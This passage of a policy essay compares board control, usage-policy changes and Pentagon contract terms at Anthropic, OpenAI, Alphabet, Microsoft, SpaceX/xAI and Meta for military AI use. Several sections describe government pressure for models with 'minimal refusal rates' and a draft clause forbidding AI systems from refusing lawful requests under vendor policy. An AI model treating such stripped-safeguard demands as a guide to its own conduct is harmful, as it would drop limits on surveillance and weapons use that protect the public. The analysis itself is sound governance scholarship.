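In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists this claim among the ten main lessons of the prospectus. If it were true without qualification, the trust would be a weak check on a chief executive who wanted to sign or refuse a military contract.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, one of the Anthropic trust's four seats belongs to a "designated" director. When the trust names someone to that seat, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to an employee vote. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which the founders do not receive.

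The designated director could cast the deciding vote in a serious conflict between the founders and the trust. Of the other six seats, the trust can freely fill three, and the founders' share decides who fills the other three.

But the founders cannot use the procedure by themselves, because the nominating committee has to object first. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, which is allowed because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", exempt from Nasdaq's usual requirement of an independent nominating committee. If directors from the trust make up the rest of the committee, she would need some of them to agree. The employees would then have to side with the committee against the trust. Even then, the founders would only have blocked a change, not gained the right to fill the seat.

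The procedure gives the founders and employees a possible veto over one director. It does not affect the trust's other three seats or let anyone reverse a board decision, so "overrule" is too strong a word for it.

The founders might also be able to change or abolish the trust. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abrogate the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. loops found no such power in the charter in force in early October, which required the trust's consent to convert its share into ordinary stock. But loops presumes that the still-unpublished trust agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. If that majority is counted like an ordinary shareholder vote, the founders now start with 50.1 percent, and Mowshowitz's claim would be much closer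 to the truth.

### Anthropic's safety committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. According to loops, both hold board seats filled by the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. KSL does not mention the committee having any power to approve contracts.

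Private agreements can give directors a say in decisions that a company's charter does not mention. An earlier version of Anthropic's charter required approval from 61 percent of directors, or from the director elected by preferred investors, for matters listed in a secret agreement. Outsiders cannot tell whether that list included government contracts.

### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI's directors had a clear legal right to dismiss their chief executive, the greatest power a board has, but they could not make the dismissal last. On November 17, 2023, they removed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). A board that tried to cancel a major government contract against its chief executive's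 wishes could run into similar trouble, especially if staff and investors supported the contract.

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation held about 26 percent of the shares at the time, slightly less than Microsoft, but special voting rights let it appoint and remove all of the Group's directors, a power Microsoft did not have.

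The Foundation can therefore formally overrule the company by replacing its board, but the two boards had almost the same members when the new structure took effect. Altman sat on both, and the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the Group's board was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. If the Group's directors had approved a questionable contract, the power to remove them would have rested mostly with those same directors.

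The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, had the power to challenge OpenAI's reorganization. They let it proceed after OpenAI made a series of commitments. OpenAI promised that within a year the Foundation would have at least two directors who did not serve on the Group's board. It also promised to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

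Other commitments protect the Safety and Security Committee, a Foundation committee that Kolter chairs. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Kolter can attend the Group's board meetings as an observer and receive information about safety. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, was a member of the committee at the time of the reorganization. His career equips him better than most directors to understand a classified deployment, though critics may reasonably ask whether he is too close to the agencies buying the models.

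It is less clear whether the committee could stop a defense contract. A contract may deploy an existing model in a new setting, while "release" more naturally refers to a new model. The committee could try to rely on its broader power to require safeguards. The readiness of OpenAI's safeguards for classified work by February 2026 was surely a safety and security question. But whether the Pentagon should be free to use the model for surveillance looks more like a policy question, and management could argue that it fell outside the committee's remit.

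The same uncertainty affects an unusual commitment that requires the Group's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This goes further than the balancing that the law requires of a public benefit corporation. If limits on military use count as a safety issue, the directors may not trade them for revenue. Otherwise, the usual balancing applies, and the directors have wide discretion.

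### Alphabet and Microsoft

Google's parent, Alphabet, has three classes of stock. Class A carries one vote per share, Class B ten and Class C none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, are both directors. They own most of the Class B stock and together held slightly more than half of all votes in recent years, enough to elect or replace the whole board. Neither has a majority alone, so the other shareholders decide when the two disagree.

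Alphabet's audit and compliance committee has traditionally overseen risks including security, legal compliance and human rights. In 2025 the company agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance, as part of a settlement with shareholders who had sued over its antitrust problems. Such a committee would be a natural place to discuss military uses of Gemini, but no public charter at Alphabet is known to require a committee that oversees a type of risk to approve each contract that creates it.

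Each Microsoft share carries one vote, and no shareholder comes close to control. The largest shareholders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, each with less than a tenth of the stock. Directors stand for election every year. In principle, this makes them easier to replace than the directors of the other four companies, but large fund managers seldom vote out a board over one line of business, particularly at a profitable company.

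Two Microsoft board committees share responsibility for AI. The audit committee deals with cybersecurity, and the environmental, social and public policy committee covers the responsible use of AI, so a classified deployment could raise issues for both. As at Alphabet, both committees review and advise, but neither has a known veto over a sale.

### SpaceX

Elon Musk founded SpaceX, runs it and controls its shareholder vote. SpaceX took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and went public in June. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* notes that SpaceX has two classes of stock, which give Musk significant voting power. In filings with the Federal Communications Commission before it went public, SpaceX put his share of the vote at nearly four fifths, far above his share of the equity.

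Musk, who runs SpaceX, therefore does not need other shareholders' agreement to choose the directors who are supposed to supervise him. The directors still owe their duties to the company and could in principle outvote him on a contract for Grok, but he could then replace them. Anthropic's founders can replace only a minority of their board, and Page and Brin have to act together to replace Alphabet's directors.

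The takeover also removed a layer of separate oversight, because xAI once had its own board. xAI was also a public benefit corporation until it gave up that status in 2024, and SpaceX is not one. SpaceX has long experience as a defense contractor and launches military satellites, so its directors probably know more about classified business than those of most AI companies. But Grok is a small part of SpaceX's very large relationship with the Pentagon, and the directors could be reluctant to risk the rest over limits on one product.

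### The five companies compared

| Company | Who elects the directors | Who can replace them | Committee for safety or security | Known board role in defense contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven; the founders' share decides the other three | The trust for its own seats, with a check on one; the founders for the rest | Safety and risk committee | None known; the earlier charter required notice to the trust before some model transfers |
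| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation elects all of them | The Foundation | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases | None known; the power over releases may not reach a contract for an existing model |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding about half the votes | Page and Brin, if they agree | Audit and compliance; a separate risk committee agreed in 2025 | None known |
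| Microsoft | Shareholders, one vote per share | Shareholders, at yearly elections | Audit; environmental, social and public policy | None known |
| SpaceX | Shareholders, with Musk controlling the vote | Musk | None known for AI | None known |

### Review of classified agreements before signing

There appears to be no public evidence that a board or committee at any of the five companies reviewed a classified AI agreement before the company signed it. Reviews may have taken place without becoming public, since companies keep board minutes confidential and have even less reason than usual to discuss a classified contract.

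The available accounts focus on chief executives. Dario Amodei negotiated with the Pentagon himself, but he may have consulted his fellow directors throughout. OpenAI signed its agreement in February 2026, and Altman acknowledged soon afterward that the company had rushed it. That haste makes a long review by the Safety and Security Committee less likely, though directors can hold an emergency call within hours.

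Companies could disclose who holds the power to decide without revealing secrets. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers keep a record of each consequential decision, including who made it, who challenged it beforehand and whether anyone could still have stopped it. The public would see a summary. Secrecy rules could cover the record's contents but not its existence. For a classified agreement, a company might disclose only when its board discussed the terms and which executive made the final decision. The paper also argues that a power to stop something is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. No board at these companies is publicly known to have used such a power on a defense contract.

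## How usage policies have been written, changed and waived for governments

Most limits on the military use of frontier models began in company usage policies, which staff write and can change on a few weeks' notice. Since January 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have loosened their rules for military or intelligence work. OpenAI and Google each deleted a ban, while Anthropic and Meta kept theirs and made exceptions for chosen governments.

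### How a usage policy binds a customer

A usage policy binds a customer because the contract refers to it. An early version of Anthropic's commercial terms required customers to follow its usage policy and let Anthropic update that policy, so customers agreed in advance to any later changes.

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs, including people who use Claude through a cloud provider or another company's product. Those people may never have signed anything with Anthropic, so in practice the policy's limits apply to them only if the company in between, such as Palantir, passes those limits on.

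Anthropic revises its usage policy about once a year. Its staff consult outside policymakers, subject experts and civil society groups, according to its *Usage Policy Update* (2025). Customers get about a month's notice of changes. The latest revision appeared on October 8, 2026, and took effect five weeks later. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributed the changes partly to Claude's longer, more independent work and partly to new patterns of misuse in weapons development, surveillance and influence operations.

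The revision also lets Anthropic act when it suspects a violation, whereas it previously reserved the right to act if it learned of one (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). It can warn customers, limit their access or cut them off. These powers are of little use if the company cannot see what the customer is doing, as with the Pentagon's use of Claude.

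Read literally, the general policy rules out much of what armed forces might want, including using Claude to develop weapons, run targeting or fire control, put weapons on drones, or manage a battlefield. A weapons manufacturer can still use it for payroll, because the policy restricts uses rather than industries. An army that wants to use Claude for much more than administrative work like payroll needs an exception.

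### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version barred users from harming themselves or others. It kept weapons as an example but dropped "military and warfare", as The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* showed by comparing the two texts.

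Read literally, the old wording covered an army's payroll as well as its missiles. Under the new wording, whether a use is allowed depends on whether it harms someone. That is easy to judge for bomb design, but much harder for an intelligence summary that an officer later uses to choose a target.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, but would not say whether the ban on harming others covered all military use. The wish for simplicity explains why the policy got shorter, but not why OpenAI removed the explicit ban on military use. A few days later, the company gave a more convincing reason. It said some national security work fit its mission, and mentioned cybersecurity tools it was helping to develop with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

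Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, called the remaining language vague and questioned how OpenAI would enforce it. West and another critic, Lucy Suchman, also pointed to OpenAI's close partnership with Microsoft, a major defense contractor that resold OpenAI's software, according to the AI Now Institute's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for Military and Warfare*. The Pentagon later authorized Microsoft's OpenAI service for classified work, which supports their point about the partnership.

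OpenAI later replaced the ban with a permission requirement. Its October 2025 policy prohibited national security and intelligence uses that the company had not reviewed and approved. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI argues that democracies should not go without these tools while their adversaries use them, but also acknowledges that giving powerful AI to any government risks concentrating power.

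OpenAI's surveillance rule also left room for government work. It restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may allow legal monitoring, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*. Anthropic's ban on surveillance was broader and had fewer exceptions, at least for customers without a special contract.

### Anthropic's exceptions for selected agencies

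In early June 2024, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned weapons design and battlefield management for every customer and had no special provision for governments. Anthropic then added a paragraph that lets it tailor the restrictions by contract to the public mission and legal authorities of "certain governmental customers" if it judges that the contract and the safeguards adequately reduce the potential harm.

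The change was easy to miss because the archived copy of the amended *Usage Policy* (2024) is still dated June 6, like the text it replaced, although the version history that Rijo describes lists another revision on June 26.

The first exceptions let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. *Expanding access to Claude for government* lists as examples fighting human trafficking, finding covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Anthropic argued more broadly that AI, used responsibly, could help elected governments serve their people and promote peace and security. It kept its bans on designing or using weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

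Anthropic considers five things before it grants an exception, according to Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*:

- whether the model suits the proposed use
- the agency's legal authorities
- the agency's willingness to keep talking with Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- the degree of independent and democratic oversight of the agency

Anthropic does not publish its answers to these questions for particular agencies, so outsiders can't tell how strictly it applies them or whether any agency has failed.

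Anthropic's public description was also narrower than the actual arrangement. In December 2025, the company still gave foreign intelligence analysis as its only example of an exception and stated that all its other restrictions remained, including the one on malicious cyber operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the Pentagon's version allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could answer that a lawful military operation is not "malicious", but a director who relied on the public description would still have been misled about what the company had agreed to.

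In emails to the Pentagon, Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. He said Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In negotiations that began in fall 2025, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but refused to drop these two. The government responded by designating the company a supply chain risk.

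Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and law professor Gilad Abiri want very different limits on military AI, but neither wants a company to set them. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Abiri thinks Anthropic resisted more forcefully than any other major AI company has, but objects that the rules depended on its chief executive's moral fortitude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) argues that legislatures, treaties and the public should decide whether AI may identify bombing targets.

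### Claude's constitution and specialized models

Anthropic also publishes a constitution describing the values and behavior it wants Claude to have, and it uses this document in training. Customers do not agree to the constitution, so it gives Anthropic no contractual right against a government that misuses the model.

Anthropic's 79-page constitution of January 2026 applies to "mainline, general-access" models. Anthropic acknowledges in the text that some models built for specialized uses do not fully fit it. According to Abiri, the company also told *TIME* that it would not necessarily train models for the US military on the same constitution.

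Abiri finds this exclusion alarming because a military customer is among the most likely to ask Claude to help concentrate power illegitimately, and its version of Claude may not have been trained to refuse. The constitution tells Claude to refuse such requests even from Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

Abiri concludes that the constitution does not govern the military models at all. Anthropic's statement said only "not necessarily," leaving open the possibility that Claude Gov, which has some of the commercial model's protections, was trained on parts of the constitution. Anthropic is not known to have published an equivalent document for its specialized models, so directors who want to know how the Pentagon's version should behave need to ask for the documents the company used to train it.

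### Meta's exception for Llama

Meta releases its Llama models as open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, but the license banned military, warfare and espionage uses. On November 4, 2024, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US agencies working on defense and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It made similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The ban still applied to everyone else.

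Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that wide use of American open models would strengthen the security of the United States and its allies in their competition with China. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers with military ties had built an intelligence tool on an older Llama model, a use Meta called unauthorized.

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker had argued the month before that commercial models like Llama are a poor basis for military systems, because developers train them on personal data that adversaries could extract and nobody knows how to remove their biases and errors. Clegg's argument about China doesn't address these problems, since an American model can still be unreliable.

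Meta's exception also changed less than a similar exception for a closed model would have, because Meta cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies or take them back. The ban had only stopped people who respect licenses, a group that generally includes American defense contractors but evidently did not include the Chinese researchers.

### Google's AI Principles

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published the company's AI Principles in June 2018 after employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. Unlike a usage policy, which restricts customers, the principles restrict what Google itself will build.

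The principles listed four kinds of AI that Google would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose violates international law and human rights

Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The pledges therefore never excluded defense customers or banned all surveillance.

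Google removed the list in February 2025. The new text commits the company to human oversight, due diligence, and following "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Under the old wording, an employee's objection that a project was a weapon would normally settle the matter, but management can now reply that the benefits outweigh the risks.

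Senior Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika announced the change. They cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" (also quoted in The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*) and argued that democracies should lead it. Human Rights Watch responded that the reversal showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, said the company would now probably work on technology that can kill people.

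On February 11, 2026, Google told the government that it was withdrawing from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest in which it had advanced. The contest was for technology that turns a commander's spoken words into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg had seen records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web.

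If those records are right, Google's reviewers could still influence a decision about a weapons project a year after the company removed its published ban. Google signed a classified agreement for Gemini about two months after it left the contest, and The Next Web infers from this that Google will sell the military access to a general model but won't build a weapon. That is plausible, but Google has not confirmed it. The company could also have left because it was short of staff, as it said. By giving only that reason, Google avoided stating a rule that employees or shareholders could hold it to next time.

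### Whether any board had to approve

None of the revisions described here is publicly known to have required board approval. Executives and spokespeople announced or defended them. Anthropic's policy leaves exceptions to "Anthropic's judgment" without specifying whether a manager, the chief executive or the board makes that judgment.

Some boards may well have discussed the changes. Pichai, Page and Brin all sat on Alphabet's board in 2018, so its directors very probably talked about the AI Principles. But directors who discussed a policy may not have had the final say on it, since Delaware law allows them to leave such decisions to management.

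Internal rules that require board approval for large contracts would not necessarily apply to a policy change, because a company can delete a sentence or grant an exception without spending anything. Unless Anthropic had a specific rule about exceptions, its managers could have permitted offensive cyber operations without asking the board.

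## What the contracts allow and forbid

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits, so a developer that signs one without exceptions cannot hold the Pentagon to usage restrictions that go beyond the law.

The order was part of an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) sent to its senior leaders. Hegseth also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that this wording can reasonably be read to cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms, because a model that refuses a lawful request limits its user much as a written ban does.

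The Pentagon had made this demand before the memorandum. In fall 2025 it told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use it "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The memorandum instructs officials and does not bind any company. It also does not contain the clause, because Hegseth left the wording to an under secretary. A developer's obligations still depend on what it signs, and the agreements known so far differ considerably.

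### How the government buys a model

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, objects to putting the military's rules and policies in one company's hands. The objection is serious because military officials, unlike vendors, answer to elected leaders. But vendors routinely restrict how the government uses their products, as Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Tillipman explains that a vendor's rights depend largely on how the government buys.

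When an agency buys a commercial product on commercial terms, it gets the vendor's standard conditions by default, including the usage policy. It can ask for broader rights, but the vendor has to agree and may charge for them. An agency that orders from a catalog run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government, gets whatever terms GSA obtained. The 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were other transaction agreements, which have no such defaults.

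### OpenAI's lawful-purposes grant

OpenAI has published a few paragraphs of its February 27, 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. They allow the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", provided each use is consistent with the law, the Pentagon's operational requirements, and "well-established safety and oversight protocols".

The first two conditions add almost nothing, because the law applies anyway and the Pentagon sets its own operational requirements. The protocols might add something, but the published text does not identify them. If they include OpenAI's safety stack (the technical safeguards around the model), OpenAI can block some lawful requests without breaking the contract. If they are the Pentagon's own protocols, blocking a lawful request might breach it. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, but it has not published the language that would settle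 a conflict between that discretion and the grant.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, in which the Pentagon at one point asked for national security models with "minimal refusal rates". The document was labeled version P00003, and a separate paper that OpenAI and the government both signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with that number.

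OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the document was a draft, that OpenAI rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. OpenAI's denial is specific and probably right, though the government blacked out the corresponding passage in the February 27 version. But a Justice Department lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, and later retracted that. If the government's lawyer could mix up the versions, a director should ask for the signed copy rather than rely on a summary.

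### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

One of OpenAI's red lines is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract is narrower, barring the system from independently directing such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

The main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use in the field, but the deputy secretary can waive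 the review if the military need is urgent.

The contract's ban would not cover a Pentagon drone that chooses its own targets and has passed both reviews, unless a law or policy requires human control over its strikes. Most people would call such a drone an autonomous weapon. Similarly, the contract forbids the model to make other high-stakes decisions only if existing rules already require a human to approve them.

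OpenAI replies that the model runs only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need it on the device. Running only in the cloud is an obstacle for a drone that has lost its data link, but less of one for a weapon that stays connected. Bloomberg Government noted that cloud networks can potentially run automated decision systems.

The contract also requires rigorous testing of any AI in these weapons before deployment, citing the directive. The Pentagon's own policy already required this, but repeating it in the contract can still be useful. A supplier ordinarily can't go to court to enforce an internal Pentagon policy, whereas OpenAI can complain if the department breaks a promise in its contract.

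A contract limit tied to department policy can weaken if the department changes or waives that policy. The January memorandum listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles, and set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not imposed by statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, but the memorandum does not mention it, and it is unclear whether the board could waive any of it.

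### Surveillance and commercially bought data

The February text required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and with several intelligence laws and orders. It also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of U.S. persons, a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents. This adds little, because the intelligence laws already impose constraints and it is hard to think of lawful monitoring that would be "unconstrained". The text also barred domestic law enforcement except as the law allows, which adds little for the same reason.

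After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on additional language on March 2. It forbids anyone to "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. It also says the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through commercially acquired personal information. The parties had not formally signed the changes when Axios' *Scoop* reported them. In September an OpenAI spokesperson said, without quoting the signed agreement, that it reflected the company's red lines.

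To see how the contract wording applies, suppose a Pentagon office buys phone location records from a data broker, and an analyst asks the model who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone near 41st Street on March 2. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, proposed this query in comments that Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts* reproduces.

Existing law probably allows the query. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company, but did not decide whether the government may buy similar records. Carson says intelligence agencies can analyze commercial databases about Americans under current law. The February contract probably allowed the query too. It protected only "private information", and Axios reported that this wording would have left location, browsing and financial data from brokers available.

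The March language makes the query harder to defend. Carson thinks it is an improvement if the Pentagon acts in good faith, but he set out how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might get around it. The lawyer could first argue that "surveillance" has a technical meaning in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), roughly the interception of communications, so analyzing purchased records does not count. This argument looks weak because the parties expressly mentioned commercially acquired information, and those words would have no effect if using such information could never be surveillance.

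Carson's stronger argument is that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest watching someone over time, while the Tulsa query is a single search with no named target. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" give the Pentagon another defense. If the analyst was looking for a foreign agent and the model also returned the names of 200 ordinary residents, the Pentagon could call those results incidental. Tillipman warns that "intentionally" could nullify the prohibition unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable results of this kind, or sets out what officials must do when they occur.

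The opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", causes another problem because it may either reinforce the ban or limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. On the second reading, the Tulsa query is permitted if it is lawful. Tillipman thinks the structure of the agreement leaves the interpretation to the Pentagon. So the March language probably goes beyond existing law, but OpenAI would have a hard time proving it in a dispute about a single search.

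### Intelligence agencies outside the agreement

The exclusion of Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA is the clearest limit in the arrangement, because existing law has no similar restriction. OpenAI has not published the contract wording for this exclusion.

The agreement still covers some intelligence work despite the exclusion. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the February 27 document lets OpenAI's engineers work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. These commands have their own intelligence staffs, whose analysts might be able to use the model in ways that NSA analysts could not.

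It is also unclear how easily the parties could lift the exclusion. OpenAI wrote that serving the NSA would require "a new agreement", while Axios quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying it would require "a follow-on modification". A company might require board approval for a new agreement but let an executive sign a modification.

### Whether the contract fixes the law at signing

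OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so that later changes could not loosen the contract's limits. If this is right, the wording matters because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives and the president can replace the executive order on intelligence that the contract cites.

The published text only partly supports OpenAI's claim that the contract freezes the law. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09, which suggests the parties meant that version. It also gives years for the intelligence statutes, but those are just part of the statutes' usual names. Mowshowitz reports that almost all the legal opinions he has seen reject OpenAI's reading, and he is very confident that the surveillance paragraph does not freeze the law. Tillipman is more cautious, because unpublished language could still fix the date.

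Even the weapons sentence may only partly guard against later policy changes. If the Pentagon replaced the directive in 2027, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 testing requirement still applied. But the ban on independently directing weapons depends on what "Department policy" requires, and that phrase has no date. Applying the law as it stood in February 2026 also doesn't restrict practices that were already legal then, such as buying data from brokers.

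### Anthropic's two prohibitions

Anthropic's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans applied even to uses the government considered lawful. The ban on autonomous warfare would cover a drone that selects its own targets, which OpenAI's contract might allow.

The Tulsa query is less clear. Mowshowitz points out that American law has no standard definition of mass domestic surveillance, and one search of one street may not be "mass". OpenAI's March language is broader in that it covers domestic surveillance of any size. A system that ran such searches across the whole country would very probably violate Anthropic's policy, even if the Pentagon's lawyers disagreed.

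Anthropic may have been willing to make exceptions. Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon on December 4, 2025, that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. He treated this as a demand for a role in approving military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

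An exception gives the Pentagon more freedom than a flat ban, so it is odd to count the offer as an additional restriction. But the Pentagon also had reason to object, because a commander under attack can hardly be expected to phone a company and wait for permission. The offer also raised a question of authority for Anthropic's directors, since someone would have had to decide within minutes whether to waive one of the company's most important rules, and it is not publicly known who.

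By late February the two sides may have been close. Bloomberg Government reported that the Pentagon offered terms that used some of Anthropic's own language, but Anthropic thought the department could still set the limits aside if it thought that necessary. The Pentagon promised to keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate", in wording that Mowshowitz attributes to Michael. That disputed phrase could let the Pentagon decide that no override was appropriate.

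Mowshowitz, relying partly on private sources, says the last obstacle was the analysis of large amounts of public and third-party data on Americans. That would fit Amodei's argument that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written for. It would also mean the Tulsa query is close to what the two sides were fighting about.

### Google and xAI

Google's classified agreement of April 2026 reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* describes it as having no exceptions for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Both claims come from a report in The Information that relied on one anonymous source. If they are accurate, the contract permits both the Tulsa query and the drone as long as they are lawful.

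xAI's terms are even less well known. The Next Web says xAI signed "without apparent restrictions", and Altman predicted in a staff meeting that xAI would tell the Pentagon it would do whatever the department wanted. Altman is a competitor, and the lack of published restrictions does not prove that the contract has none.

Biddle's documents include OpenAI's February amendment, but the government blacked out its entire "System Oversight" section. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, though the government had not yet produced those companies' contracts for classified networks.

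Seven of the companies in the Pentagon's May announcement agreed to allow "any lawful use" in classified work, according to a Guardian report relayed by Claw Times. OpenAI was one of the seven, so the phrase evidently does not rule out additional limits.

### What a company can do about a breach

Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that believes the government has broken the terms usually has to keep working during the dispute. It files a claim under the Contract Disputes Act and, if it wins, usually receives money months or years later. For work vital to national security, a stronger version of the standard clause extends the duty to keep working to claims that the government breached the contract. The government, unlike the supplier, can also end the contract whenever it likes and order certain changes.

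Other transaction agreements fall outside the Contract Disputes Act. Tillipman explains that the parties may copy the Act's procedures but do not have to, so a company's rights to object, suspend service or leave depend on what it negotiated. The result can be better than under the ordinary rules if a careful developer obtains the right to suspend one disputed use at once, or worse if a hurried one ends up with no clear procedure.

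OpenAI did not say which kind of contract it signed in February. The Intercept's documents indicate that the deal expanded its other transaction agreement from 2025, so the ordinary disputes process probably does not apply unless the parties wrote it in.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms. It has not published how much notice it would have to give or whether the government would get time to fix the violation. Termination would withdraw the model from every user, including those who followed the rules, and could not undo a search or strike that had already happened. The Pentagon might also refuse to give up the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

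A developer that sells through a prime contractor is usually in a weaker position to enforce its terms. If an agency misused Claude on Palantir's platform, Anthropic would normally have to bring any contract claim against Palantir, which may not have broken any promise itself and would not want to lose the customer.

### Federal procurement clauses on AI

Standard clauses could settle some of these questions for many companies at once. In March 2026 GSA proposed one that extended the any-lawful-use idea to civilian agencies. It would have barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". It would have overridden conflicting terms in a vendor's commercial agreements, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. It would also have prohibited foreign AI systems, including components from foreign developers.

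The March draft went much further than the contract language OpenAI published. It would have made many refusals of lawful requests a breach, whereas one can at least argue that OpenAI's contract allows a safeguard to block such requests.

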